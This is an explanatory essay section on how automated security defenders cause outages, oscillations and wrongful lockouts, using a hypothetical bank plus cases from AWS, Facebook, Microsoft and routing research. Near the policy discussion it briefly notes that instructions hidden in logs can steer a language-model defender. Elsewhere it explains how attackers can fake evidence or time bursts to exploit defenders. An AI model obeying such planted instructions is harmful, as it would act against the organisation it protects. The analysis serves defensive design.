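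*Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, reported that the causes of the outages were still unclear but that rushed patching was likely to be a major factor. AI tools had made software flaws much faster and cheaper to find. Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, said that companies' patching was at times "creating short-term disruption". Yuval Itzchakov, co-founder of a security company, told Reuters that emergency patches were going into core infrastructure within hours, often without full testing, and were changing components "that everything else depends on", as in the password server example.

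The case for blaming patches grew stronger over the following days, though not everyone accepted it. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reported that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked both the NSA failure and the bank outages to botched patches. In *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026), the bank's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, blamed recent glitches on real-time cybersecurity patching with AI. But *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (Crosscheck, 2026) pointed out that an influential early report relied on three anonymous sources and was contradicted by explanations from JPMorgan, the NSA and the aviation regulator. It is reasonable to believe that patches caused some of the bank outages, for which Moynihan's statement is the best evidence, and to leave the cause of the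 others open.

AI found many of the flaws, but staff decided which patches to install and when, so the outages are not a case of a self-protecting system running out of control. But the staff had some of the same blind spots as a badly designed defender. Amit Shah, the head of an AI company, told Forlini that the person approving a patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". Organisations were also pushing through more patches at once than the system was designed for, according to a congressional official quoted in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI...* (Tangermann, 2026).

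The security firm VulnCheck counted 100,000 publicly disclosed flaws in 2026, and attackers were known to have exploited 1,363 of them, or about 1.4 per cent. Suppose an exploited flaw would cost the imaginary bank $10 million, and an untested patch has a 1 per cent chance of causing an outage that costs $20 million. For a flaw picked at random, installing the patch untested would prevent at most $140,000 in losses on average but cause $200,000 in outage losses, so the bank should test it first. If attackers are already using the flaw against other banks, the chance of a loss may be 30 per cent, and the bank should install the patch at once. The 1.4 per cent figure is only a rough guide because it leaves out attacks nobody has noticed and would presumably be higher if organisations patched less.

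Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance defended the patching to Forlini, saying that closing a cracked bridge for repairs is disruptive but a collapse is obviously worse. This is a good argument for closing a bridge that might collapse, but closing all of a city's cracked bridges on the same morning would still be a mistake.

### When waiting does more harm

Steinhauer's point does apply to attacks that spread quickly. Booker and Musman (2020), in *A Model-Based, Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Automated Cyber Response*, argued that attacks can move far too fast for a person to make each decision, so a defender needs considerable autonomy. They wanted people to supply the preferences that the defender uses to weigh a response's drawbacks against its benefits. *RRE* describes a response engine for such fast-spreading attacks. The engine treats defence as a game against an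 opponent and allows for the possibility that an alert is false.

Suppose the suspected intruder on the bank's password server is a worm that doubles the number of infected servers every two minutes. After ten minutes it would have infected 32 servers, and soon afterwards all 40. Each infected server takes 24 hours to rebuild, so if the suspicion is correct, isolating the first server immediately saves the other 39 and avoids 936 server-hours of rebuilding. If the probability that the worm is real is 0.6, the expected saving is about 562 server-hours.

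Isolation still loses 31 server-hours, because the 30 other servers need the password server. But the defender should now isolate it even if the chance of a worm is only 5 per cent, since the expected saving would be about 47 server-hours.

Waiting for better evidence would be a mistake too. In two minutes the worm infects one more server, which adds an expected loss of 0.6 × 24, or about 14 server-hours. At most, the defender would learn that there is no worm and avoid a needless isolation, which is worth 0.4 × 31, or about 12 server-hours. If it waits ten minutes for an analyst to answer the phone, the expected loss is 446 server-hours. Caiazzi and colleagues also found that, in their models, changing how long a single action takes could completely change the best strategy for both sides.

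The defender is right to isolate the server early because a worm would do far more damage than isolation would. But acting early also makes the defender easier to fool. It isolates the server when the chance of a worm is above about 3 per cent, so an attacker who can fake that much evidence can make it shut down logins on 30 servers without writing a worm.

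## Why do defenders oscillate or set off cascades?

When the bank's defender blocks an address or isolates a server, it changes what it will measure next. Fewer logins arrive, or the same work falls on fewer machines. The defender may then react to the effects of its own response as if an attacker had caused them. It oscillates if its reactions alternate, and it sets off a cascade if each response creates the conditions for another of the same kind. Chess and colleagues listed feedback loops alongside viruses and worms as problems that autonomic systems would have to detect and eliminate.

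### Late evidence

Suppose honest customers keep the bank's login servers at 70 per cent load, and a flood of junk connections pushes the load to 90 per cent. The defender can turn connections away before they reach the servers, but it can't tell honest ones from junk. Once a minute it reads the load and adjusts its filter by the full difference between that reading and 70 per cent. If the reading is up to date, the defender turns away enough connections to cut the load by 20 points, and the load stays at 70 per cent.

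Now suppose each reading is a minute old.

| Minute | Actual load | Reading | Change to the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 70% | None |
| 1 | 90% | 90% | Turn away 20 points more |
| 2 | 70% | 90% | Turn away 20 points more |
| 3 | 50% | 70% | None |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | Admit 20 points more |
| 5 | 70% | 50% | Admit 20 points more |
| 6 | 90% | 70% | None |

Minute 6 is the same as minute 0, so the cycle repeats for as long as the flood lasts. The mistake comes at minute 2, when the defender corrects an excess it has already removed. It therefore turns away honest customers at minutes 3 and 4, and by minute 6 it has opened the filter completely during the attack.

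The size of the correction matters as well as the delay. Engineers use the term "gain" for how strongly the response changes for a given change in the measurement. If the defender corrected by half the difference, the load would dip to 65 per cent and then settle near 70. If it corrected by more than the full difference, the swings would grow. If the goal leaves out the harm of turning customers away, it gives a designer no reason to prefer the smaller correction.

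### One threshold for starting and stopping

A defender with up-to-date evidence can still switch back and forth if it starts and ends a response at the same threshold. Suppose the bank asks every customer for a code whenever failed logins exceed 600 a minute. During a steady attack, the count might be 590, 610, 595 and 605 over four successive minutes, so the defender would turn the code requirement on, off and on again.

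The same flaw can mislead anyone who reads the records afterwards. In *DDoS on Repeat*, a study of attacks that flood a target with junk traffic, Kopp and Hohlfeld (2025) showed that a fixed detection threshold can make one continuous attack look like a series of separate ones.

A common remedy for oscillation is hysteresis, which means ending the response at a lower level than the one that starts it. But one protective rule in the internet's routing system had a wide gap between these two levels and still prolonged the disruption it was supposed to limit.

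### Route flap damping

Each network on the internet tells its neighbours which addresses it can reach and how. A faulty link can make a route disappear and reappear repeatedly, which engineers call flapping, and each change makes other routers recalculate their routes. In the 1990s, engineers introduced route flap damping, in which a router temporarily ignores a route that changes too often. The rule protects against instability whatever the cause, so it isn't a security defender. *BGP Route Flap Damping* (Villamizar, 1998) set out the standard, which was meant to prevent sustained oscillation without slowing the recovery of normally stable routes.

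*Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence* (Mao, Govindan and colleagues, 2002) found that route flap damping could penalise a route that had gone down and come back only once. A router keeps a penalty score for each route it receives from each neighbour. With the default settings on Cisco routers, the score rises by 1,000 when the neighbour withdraws the route and by 500 when it switches to a different path. The score halves every 15 minutes. The router stops using the route when the score passes 2,000 and starts again when the score falls below 750.

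Suppose five networks all connect to one another, and network 1 withdraws its route to some destination. The other four try to reach the destination through one another. Each announces its new path, finds that it doesn't work and tries a longer one. A router attached only to network 5 receives three new paths and then a withdrawal. Each new path adds 500 to the score and the withdrawal adds 1,000, so the score reaches almost 2,500. If network 1 now restores the route, the router ignores it until the score has fallen to 750, which takes about 26 minutes. The router has no other way to reach the destination, so it is cut off until then.

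In Mao and colleagues' simulations of larger groups of networks, the delay rose to about an hour, compared with less than 30 seconds without damping. In their simulation of a small piece of the real internet, damping delayed recovery in 11 of 50 runs and raised the average delay from under 2 seconds to about 4 minutes. Routing records from two separate days contained 8,533 and 6,828 sequences of changes long enough to trigger the problem, but the records don't show which routers then ignored a working route. In *Route Flap Damping*, a 2002 message to a mailing list, a network operator did report seeing severe cases that summer.

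The rule failed because it counted the network's reactions to one event as four separate events. A security defender could make the same mistake. If one of the bank's servers fails and thousands of customers log in again at once, the defender may treat the rush as an attack. The gap between the two thresholds would then prolong the mistaken response, because it makes the defender slower to end any response.

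### A response that hides the attack

Suppose an attacker at one address sends the bank 200 password guesses a minute. The defender blocks the address if more than 100 guesses reach the login service in a minute, and lifts the block if fewer do.

| Minute | Guesses sent | Guesses that reach the login service | Defender's action at the end of the minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | Block |
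| 2 | 200 | 0 | Unblock |
| 3 | 200 | 200 | Block |
| 4 | 200 | 0 | Unblock |

The block stops all guesses in minute 2, so the defender classifies the threat as over and lifts the block, and the attack resumes. As this cycle repeats, half of the 12,000 guesses sent each hour get through, and honest customers who share the address lose access half the time. If the defender's goal is to end attacks, it will log 30 successes an hour, one for each block.

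Hysteresis doesn't help, because the count falls to zero. A minimum block of ten minutes would let only one guess in 11 through, but it would also shut out the honest customers for ten minutes in every 11. Counting the guesses it turns away would work better, because the defender could then detect whether the attack is still going on.

When junk traffic overwhelms a network, the operator can ask neighbouring networks to discard everything sent to the address under attack, which is called blackholing. The operator then can't see when the attack stops. Giotsas and colleagues (2017), in *Inferring BGP Blackholing Activity in the Internet*, found that over 70 per cent of these blocks lasted a minute or less. But when they grouped blocks on the same address that were less than five minutes apart, only 4 per cent of the groups were that short. Several operators explained that they lift a block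 to check whether the attack is over and restore it if it isn't.

These are real cases of security defences switching on and off, but the operators have a good reason for it. They know that seeing no attack traffic during a block doesn't prove the attack has ended, so they unblock the address to check. Blackholing takes the whole address offline, and checking often lets service return soon after the attack ends. The bank's defender also blocks and unblocks, but doesn't realise that the attack may still be under way.

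### Two defenders that correct each other

Suppose one program at the bank asks more customers for codes when thefts rise, and another asks fewer when too many customers abandon their logins. Either program might reach a stable setting if it ran alone. Together, they can keep reversing each other's changes. The first program demands more codes, more customers give up, the second program removes the codes, thefts rise, and the first program brings them back. Neither program has a rule for how many abandoned logins are worth accepting to prevent a theft.

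*The Vision of Autonomic Computing* warned that autonomic systems might never settle, because each part would adapt to surroundings made up largely of other adapting parts. Even if nothing outside the system changes, one part's adjustment can lead the others to adjust again. "There are no guarantees of convergence," Kephart and Chess wrote, citing experiments in which such systems had become unstable. They added that the field had almost no major theorems about learning among adapting parts, so nobody could say in general which systems would settle.

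*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case involving two protective programs, neither of them a security defender. When an air-conditioning failure made a computer overheat, the program that managed temperature put it to sleep. The program that distributed work then treated the sleeping computer as idle and assigned it more work. The computer overheated again, and the cycle repeated. Each program did what its designers intended, but the second had no information about why the computer was idle. Similarly, if the bank's defender isolates a server without notifying the program that distributes customers, that program may send more customers to the server because it appears idle.

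### An attacker who adapts

An attacker who learns a defender's timing can exploit it. Suppose the bank's defender takes 30 seconds to recognise a flood, then turns away half of all logins for ten minutes. The attacker can send junk for 30 seconds, stop, and start again when the ten minutes are up. The bank then spends 95 per cent of its time in the restricted mode, although the attacker is active for only 5 per cent. A minimum waiting time, which a designer might add to prevent rapid switching, makes this kind of attack easier.

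Real attackers do send floods in short, regular bursts, which can end before the usual defences take effect. Kopp and Hohlfeld examined four months of traffic from 2023 at a major internet exchange, where many networks connect. They found 102 such attacks, made up of 2,870 bursts, and reported that the bursts were 27 per cent of the floods they observed. This percentage counts each burst as a separate flood. If each of the other floods was a separate attack, the 102 burst attacks were a little over 1 per cent of all attacks.

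Kopp and Hohlfeld also had to rule out cases in which the attack was continuous and a defence was switching on and off, because the discarded traffic can look the same as in an attack that starts and stops. An engineer reading the bank's logs could likewise struggle to tell whether the attacker or the defender was causing the swings.

### How isolating two servers can take down ten

Suppose ten of the bank's servers process payments, each at 75 per cent load. An intruder who uses a server for other work can push its load up, so the defender removes any server above 90 per cent. It isolates two servers on suspicion. The remaining eight have to do the work of 7.5 fully loaded servers, so each runs at 7.5/8, or 93.75 per cent. The defender then removes all eight, although none has an intruder, and payments stop.

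If the defender had isolated only one server, the other nine would have run at about 83 per cent and nothing else would have happened. In general, when k of n servers with load u are removed, the load on the rest is nu/(n − k). This stays at or below a threshold T as long as

k ≤ n × (1 − u/T)

Here the limit is 10 × (1 − 75/90), or about 1.7, so the defender can safely remove one server but not two. At 60 per cent load, it could remove three. A defender that safely isolates two servers on a quiet night can therefore bring down the whole group by doing the same on payday, when load is higher. A map of which servers depend on which won't show this danger if it leaves out the load they share.

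The cascade can also turn into an oscillation. Once the eight servers are removed, their load falls to zero. If the defender restores every server whose load is below 90 per cent, all eight return, their load rises to 93.75 per cent again, and they once more qualify for removal.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues analysed a similar failure at a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. Several servers had crashed, and the rest became so busy that they stopped sending the regular messages that showed they were working. The program that managed the servers classed these busy ones as failed, put them to sleep and woke idle servers to replace them. Servers went to sleep quickly but woke slowly, so those still running became even busier in the meantime, and more of them stopped sending messages. When the replacements woke, they were overloaded too because the old servers were asleep. The number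 of active servers kept swinging even after the crashed ones had recovered.

This program was meant to keep enough servers running, and there was no attacker. But a security defender that isolates unresponsive servers could fail in the same way, since both an intrusion and an overload can stop a server from responding. Farahbakhsh and colleagues prevented the swings in their model of the platform by delaying each sleep command until the replacement servers were awake.

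### Failures that outlast their cause

In the gaming case, the crashes started a failure that then kept itself going. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues named this pattern "metastable failure" in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021). Brooker, an engineer at Amazon's cloud-computing division, gives a simple example in *Metastability and Distributed Systems* (2021). A brief fault creates a queue, and customers give up waiting and send new requests, which join the back of the queue. The servers then work at full speed, but they only answer requests that customers have already abandoned. Brooker notes that control engineers already knew about such failures.

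In Farahbakhsh and colleagues' model of repeated requests, a short surge can overload a server permanently. The server can handle 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. Customers who get no answer try again every four steps, so 20 overdue requests add five retries per step and use up the spare capacity. With more than 20 overdue, the queue grows and more requests become overdue. The retries then keep the server overloaded even after the surge ends.

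At the bank, a retry could also look like a password guess. If the login page slowed down, the defender might block customers who kept retrying, and their further attempts would look like more evidence of an attack.

Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 failures of this kind at 11 organisations. They attributed at least four of 15 major outages at Amazon's cloud division over a decade to this pattern. The outages with a reported length mostly lasted between 1.5 and 73.5 hours. Retries sustained more than half of the failures, and engineers had to reduce the load directly to recover from more than half. These counts are approximate because some reports lacked detail and the researchers had to use their judgement. The usual triggers were faulty software, engineers' mistakes and surges in demand,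 so the study applies to computer systems generally and doesn't measure how often security defenders cause such failures.

*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) notes that retries are a standard way to make a system more reliable. They help when an error is brief and isolated, so an engineer looking at ordinary days will see only the benefit. Bronson and colleagues treat the loop that sustains a failure as its root cause, because many different triggers can start the same loop. Stopping an attacker may therefore not restore the bank's service, and a defender that stops work once the attacker has gone could leave customers without access for hours.

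### The Amazon outage of October 2025

On 19 and 20 October 2025, protective automation contributed to a long outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud division, which runs servers and databases for other companies. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the outage in detail.

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | The DynamoDB database loses its entry in the internet's address directory |
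| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers restore the entry, but AWS still can't start new servers |
| 5:28 a.m. | New servers begin to start again |
| 5:30 a.m. | Customers begin to see connection errors as health checks remove working machines |
| 6:52 a.m. | Monitoring detects the problem with the health checks |
| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers disable automatic failover, which ends the connection errors |
| 2:09 p.m. | Engineers turn automatic failover back on |

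The outage began when a program acted on an outdated check. Several copies of the program were updating the directory independently, so that the failure of one wouldn't stop the others. One copy checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force, but then ran into long delays, during which a second copy installed a much newer plan. The first copy, relying on its old check, overwrote that plan with its own. The second copy then deleted the first copy's plan because it was out of date, which left the database with no address. Engineers had to repair this because the automation couldn't.

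The next stage of the outage continued after the database recovered. During the database failure, a system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them. When the database returned, the system tried to reconnect to all of them at once. This took so long that attempts timed out before they finished and went back into the queue. Engineers limited new work and began restarting parts of the system at 4:14 a.m., and it had recovered by 5:28.

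AWS then brought new servers into use before their network settings had fully reached them. Health checks failed on working servers, so the automation removed them, then restored them when the next check succeeded. The constant switching overloaded the health-check system and delayed its results. Those delays triggered automatic failover, a safeguard that shifts traffic away from a group of data centres that appears to have failed. Failover took more capacity out of service, leaving some applications without enough.

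The health checks, like the bank's defender, could remove a working server on weak evidence, though none of this automation was defending against an attacker. The errors stopped when engineers turned off automatic failover, and AWS said it would limit how much capacity this mechanism could remove. The engineers were able to leave failover off for four and a half hours. The bank might not be able to switch off its defender for that long during an attack, because the attacker could exploit the gap.

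### Switching on purpose

Some defenders deliberately change their state to make an attacker's work harder, which is called moving target defence. For example, every ten minutes the bank could randomly choose 36 of its 40 servers to serve customers and inspect the other four. An intruder couldn't predict when the bank would take a compromised server out of use. If the 40 servers normally run at 75 per cent load, the 36 would run at about 83 per cent, so customers would probably notice nothing.

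From outside, the bank's rotation might look like the gaming platform's failure, because servers keep going in and out of use in both. The difference would show if the defender's measurements stopped changing. The rotation would continue, because it follows a chosen schedule with the number of active servers fixed in advance, whereas a harmful oscillation would stop, because it consists of reactions to changing measurements. Blackholing operators fall in between, since they respond to what they measure but deliberately switch blackholing on and off to learn whether an attack has ended.

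Deliberate switching can still cause trouble if other programs don't account for it. The bank would have to give its health checks a list of the four servers out of use for inspection. Otherwise, the checks could report four failures every ten minutes and trigger the replacement of working servers.

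## How do legitimate users get locked out?

A bank's self-protecting system can classify 999 of every 1,000 honest sessions correctly and still lock out far more honest customers than thieves, because honest customers greatly outnumber thieves.

### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose 100 of the bank's million daily sessions are hostile. The base rate, meaning the hostile share of all activity, is then 1 in 10,000. The bank's detector catches 99 per cent of the hostile sessions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest.

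| Sessions | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Honest | About 1,000 | About 998,900 | 999,900 |

The detector raises about 1,100 flags a day, and only 9 per cent of them are right. If the defender locks the account on every flag, it shuts out about 1,000 honest customers a day. It will do this if it counts only the bank's costs, because a lock is then justified whenever the chance that a flag is right exceeds about 1 per cent. Counting the customer's costs as well raises that threshold to 17 per cent, so a flag alone does not justify a lock.

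Let b be the base rate, d the share of hostile sessions that the detector catches, and f the share of honest sessions that it flags. The probability that a flagged session is hostile is

b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Catching more thieves hardly changes the share of flags that are correct. Even if the detector caught every thief (d = 100 per cent), only 9.1 per cent of its flags would be correct. For nine flags in ten to be correct, it can raise only 11 false flags a day, so the false-flag rate f has to fall from 0.1 per cent to about 0.001 per cent.

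Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, used the example of a small computer network to show how false alarms can outnumber real ones. He assumed a million log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. For two-thirds of its alarms to be right, even a detector that missed nothing could wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 100,000 harmless records. Axelsson guessed the number of intrusions, but the same problem arises wherever intrusions are rare.

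Axelsson worried mainly that a security officer would learn to ignore the alarms. Research on operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most would stop trusting a device that was wrong half the time. An automatic defender keeps acting on false alarms no matter how many there have been, so the harm falls instead on customers who are wrongly locked out.

The base rate can also change overnight. If thieves with a list of stolen passwords start 10,000 of a day's million sessions, the same detector raises 9,900 correct flags and 990 false ones, so 91 per cent of its flags are right. Locking accounts on every flag may then be sensible, although it was a mistake the day before. If a designer tests the defender on data in which half the sessions are hostile, an even higher share of flags will be right, but that figure is a poor guide to the defender's accuracy on an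 ordinary day.

The defender estimated a 60 per cent chance that the 3:10 a.m. login was hostile. On an ordinary day, when 1 in 10,000 sessions is hostile, that estimate requires evidence about 15,000 times as common in hostile sessions as in honest ones. A flag from this detector is only 990 times as common in hostile sessions, so the defender also needs other evidence, such as the failed logins to 30 other accounts from the same address.

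### Microsoft's false alerts of April 2025

A single faulty process can produce thousands of false positives at once, which couldn't be predicted from an average error rate. In April 2025, Microsoft's sign-in service, Entra ID, locked out users at many organisations after wrongly flagging their credentials as leaked.

Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) reproduces the explanation that Microsoft's support staff gave customers. On Friday 18 April, Microsoft discovered that its internal logs had been storing some users' refresh tokens, which keep people signed in. It corrected the logging and cancelled the tokens as a precaution, but in doing so "inadvertently generated alerts" that the users' credentials might be compromised. Microsoft had no indication that anyone had misused the tokens.

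Cancelling a token only forces the user to sign in again, but here the alert led to a lockout. Entra ID blocked the account of the site's author, who administers an affected system, because it now counted the account as at risk. Microsoft's public status page for administrators showed no problem, so there was no quick way to tell the false alert from a real one. The author thought it was false but reset the password anyway, which restored access.

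Reports differ on the cause. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* blamed a newly installed program for revoking credentials, and TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* noted that Microsoft had given users different explanations. Microsoft dated the alerts to Sunday 20 April, but the author's log shows the new program cancelling tokens on Saturday, about a minute after it first appeared. The log suggests that the two explanations are compatible and that the new program did the cancelling Microsoft described.

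Whatever the exact cause, the only evidence against these users came from an earlier protective measure, as with the oscillating defenders. The lockout was also harsher than the alert justified. Office 365 for IT Pros notes that a leaked password isn't a huge problem for an account with strong extra authentication. Even if the alert had been true, demanding that authentication again would probably have been enough.

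### The Facebook outage of October 2021

A protective rule can also lock out the engineers who would repair the damage. This happened on 4 October 2021, when Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for about seven hours.

Facebook (2021) reported the next day that a command run during routine maintenance had disconnected the entire network linking its data centres. The command was meant to assess the network's capacity. An auditing tool should have stopped it, but a bug in the tool let it through.

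The protective rule then made the outage worse. Facebook's smaller sites answer DNS queries, which translate a name typed into a browser into the numerical address of a server. Each site stops advertising its address to the internet if it can't reach the data centres, because that usually means its connection is faulty. The rule makes sense when one site has a problem and the others can presumably take over. But no site could reach the data centres that day, so they all stopped advertising their addresses, and nobody could reach the DNS servers even though they were still running.

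Keeping a few sites visible whatever their condition might have helped Facebook's engineers, because the loss of DNS broke many of the internal tools they used to investigate outages. It wouldn't have restored the service, since the data centres were cut off anyway. The engineers had also lost their normal network access and the separate emergency network. Data Center Dynamics' *Facebook blames major outage on maintenance work* reported that employees couldn't get into their offices or use the company's security login.

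Facebook had to send engineers to the data centres. The buildings were hard to enter, and the company had chosen equipment that was hard to modify even with physical access. These precautions against intruders also delayed the engineers. Facebook also had to restore service carefully, because a sudden return of traffic could have caused new crashes. It had practised for large failures, but never for the loss of this whole network.

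Santosh Janardhan, the company's vice-president of infrastructure, still thought that better everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. That is reasonable if the event is rare, but a defender that can disconnect its own network makes it less rare. If the bank's engineers sign in through the same password server as everyone else, a defender that isolates the server also shuts out the people who could reconnect it, unless they have emergency access that doesn't depend on that server.

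### Lockouts that an attacker causes

If a bank locks accounts after ten wrong passwords, an attacker can shut a customer out by entering ten wrong passwords in the customer's name, without having to fool the detector. *Passlab* (2020), which describes a tool for choosing password rules, notes that lockout protects strongly against guessing but creates this weakness. Even a half-hour lock can decide an online auction, and according to *CompChall* (2011), Yahoo! reported that bidders had used lockout to block their rivals.

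A system can correctly detect an attack on a customer's account and still lock the customer out, because it responds by blocking access to the account instead of acting against the attacker. Even a perfect detector would not prevent this.

A stricter limit on password attempts makes this kind of lockout easier, while a looser one gives thieves more guesses. *Passlab* uses collections of leaked passwords to estimate how likely each successive guess is to succeed. The designer can then allow customers the largest number of attempts that keeps a thief's chance of success below a set level.

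*DALock* (2020) describes a lockout method designed to distinguish attackers, who try popular passwords, from legitimate users, who usually mistype their own. For each account, it keeps one count of failed attempts and another that rises faster when the attempted passwords are common. In one simulation with real password data, the method locked 0.08 per cent of accounts that nobody was attacking, compared with 4 per cent under a three-attempt limit. The attacker's success rate was 0.05 per cent, compared with 1 per cent under a ten-attempt limit.

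These results are promising, but each one compares the new method with whichever rule does worse, the strict rule on lockouts and the lenient rule on thefts. The lockout figure also leaves out accounts under attack. An attacker can still lock an account on purpose, for example by trying popular passwords, which would quickly raise the second count.

### False evidence and altered policies

An attacker can also get legitimate users locked out by making them look hostile. The bank's defender relies on addresses, device records and reports from other programs, and an outsider may be able to influence some of these. If the bank shares warnings with other banks, a false report about an office's address could lock everyone in that office out of several banks at once.

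Chess and colleagues warned in 2003 that autonomic systems would depend on accurate information from one another and from the outside world, and that protecting them from deception was still a mostly unsolved problem. In the short term, they proposed that a system rely only on sources a person had explicitly declared trustworthy. They expected that software would have to make more of these judgements itself as systems grew. This is hard when information crosses between organisations, because a supplier's security policy may forbid it to reveal where the information came from.

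A list of trusted sources would not have prevented the Microsoft lockouts, since the false alerts came from Microsoft. Requiring corroboration helps guard against both forged and mistaken alerts. For example, a bank might ask for a code after a warning from another bank, but block access only if its own logs also show signs of an attack. The second piece of evidence has to be independent, because several warnings can repeat the same mistaken report.

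Chess and colleagues proposed that a system isolate its compromised parts through changes to high-level policies. That would be fast, but an intruder who could change the policies could also have the system isolate healthy parts, without forging evidence against them. Every isolation would comply with the policy in force, so an auditor who checked the system's actions against that policy would find nothing wrong.

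Chess and colleagues pointed out, however, that if the policy is safe from tampering, the protecting part can usually enforce it against a program that an intruder has altered. The bank could therefore require two people to approve every policy change, but this would also slow down staff trying to correct a mistake, as precautions did at Facebook. If the defender is a language model, an attacker may not need to touch the stored policy, because instructions hidden in the logs the model reads can have a similar effect.

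### Responses milder than a lock

On an ordinary day, 91 per cent of the flags are wrong, so the bank needs a response that most honest customers can get past. It could ask for a code, which would also serve as a second test. Suppose 98 per cent of honest customers can enter the code, but only 10 per cent of thieves can. Of the day's flagged sessions, about 20 honest ones and 89 hostile ones would fail the test. A session that fails is therefore 82 per cent likely to be hostile, which makes locking the account much easier to justify.

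If no code arrives, the bank could instead let the session continue with a $300 spending limit. The table compares these options using the earlier figures of $5,000 for a theft, $1,000 for a wrongful lock and $1 for the time to enter a code, plus an assumed $200 for the trouble the spending limit causes an honest customer.

| Response to the day's flags | Harm to honest customers | Thefts | Total |
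|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | $495,000 | $495,000 |
| Lock every flagged account | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Ask for a code, and lock the account if none arrives | $21,000 | $50,000 | $71,000 |
| Ask for a code, and limit spending if none arrives | $5,000 | $77,000 | $82,000 |

Locking every flagged account does twice as much harm as ignoring the flags. But if the bank counts only its own $50 cost for each wrongful lock, the second and third rows both come to about $50,000, and the bank has little reason to use codes.

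The last two rows are so close that a small change can reverse their order. Counting the harm to the 89 customers whose stolen passwords the thieves were using adds $89,000 to the third row and about $18,000 to the fourth, which makes the spending limit the better choice. But a spending limit doesn't protect confidentiality, because the thief can still read the customer's statements.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises that failing to cancel a compromised means of login usually has worse consequences than cancelling a sound one by mistake. This advice concerns customers who ask for a cancellation. Most people who report a stolen phone are presumably telling the truth, so real compromises make up a far larger share of these requests than of the bank's flags. At the bank, a theft costs five times as much as a wrongful lock, but locking on every flag causes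 about ten wrongful locks for each theft it prevents.

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require a service to stop accepting a password or other authenticator after at most 100 consecutive failed logins on one account, while the payment-card standard allows only ten. Agencies may set a limit lower than 100. NIST chose 100 to balance the chance of a correct guess against the need for account recovery. A hundred guesses at a random six-digit code have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. Passwords are easier to guess because many people choose the same ones. In *DALock*'s simulation, ten attempts had a 1 per cent success rate.

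The limit applies to the authenticator, not the whole account. A customer whose password has been disabled can still log in with another method if they have registered one that is sufficient by itself. Otherwise they have to go through account recovery, because the password won't start working again on its own.

Locks that expire are easier on customers. According to a separate NIST requirement on failed logins, reproduced in CSF Tools' *03.01.08*, automatic lockouts are mostly temporary because they could otherwise be used to deny service. But an attacker can resume guessing once the lock expires. Ten attempts every half hour come to 480 a day, whereas a limit of 100 consecutive failures would end the guessing on the first day.

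To make it harder for an attacker to lock out the owner, NIST suggests a wait after each failed login that grows from perhaps 30 seconds to an hour as the limit approaches. If the waits grew evenly, 100 attempts would take about two days. A successful login should clear the earlier failures, so a customer who uses the bank every day would rarely reach the limit. But if the wait applies to everyone who tries the account, the owner may have to wait an hour because of the attacker's failed attempts.

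NIST also suggests a test to screen out automated programs, and checks on whether the IP address, location and timing are normal for the customer. The bank could then slow down logins from unfamiliar devices while letting the customer's usual phone log in at once. This is probably the best protection against lockouts caused by attackers, because failed logins on other devices would no longer lock out the owner's phone. It does little for the traveller at 3:10 a.m., who has a new phone and is in an unusual location.

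### Who bears the errors, and how customers get back in

False positives tend to fall on the same users repeatedly. Even if a detector wrongly flags only one session in 1,000 overall, someone who often changes countries or shares an IP address with thousands of strangers may trigger it every month, while a customer who always logs in from the same place never does.

NIST warns that a failure which inconveniences one person can do disproportionate harm to another. When a bank locks an account, a customer with a second account may barely notice, while someone else may be unable to buy medicine. NIST recommends that organisations compare their results across groups of users, such as by region, age or sex, which could reveal problems that don't show up in the overall error rate.

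The bank pays part of the cost of lockouts through its help desk. *CompChall* estimated that if each user locked an account once every five years, support would cost at least $5 per user per year, or $25 per lockout. At that rate, 1,000 wrongful locks would cost the bank at least $25,000 a day. The bank can track this expense, but it won't know that a customer missed a flight unless somebody asks.

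NIST says a customer can regain access to an account by using a recovery code saved in advance, receiving a new code at a registered address, having one sent to a trusted friend or relative, or proving their identity again. It also encourages services to have each customer keep at least two separate ways to log in. If a service has only suspended a suspect authenticator, the customer should be able to log in another way and reactivate it. Suspension is therefore a good choice when the evidence is weak.

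A thief could also use any method of recovering a locked account, so NIST wants recovery to be easy for legitimate users but resistant to exploitation. These aims conflict. Sending a code to the customer's phone is convenient, while checking their identity again is safer and doesn't depend on the phone, but takes longer.

The wait also depends on how many other people the defender has locked out. If each recovery call takes 15 minutes, 1,000 calls a day require 250 hours of staff time. If staff can handle only 800 calls a day, the queue grows by 200 people a day. After five days, a wrongly locked-out customer who would have waited an hour on a quiet day waits more than 24 hours, even if the defender's settings haven't changed.

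## Do learned and language-model defenders fail in the same ways?

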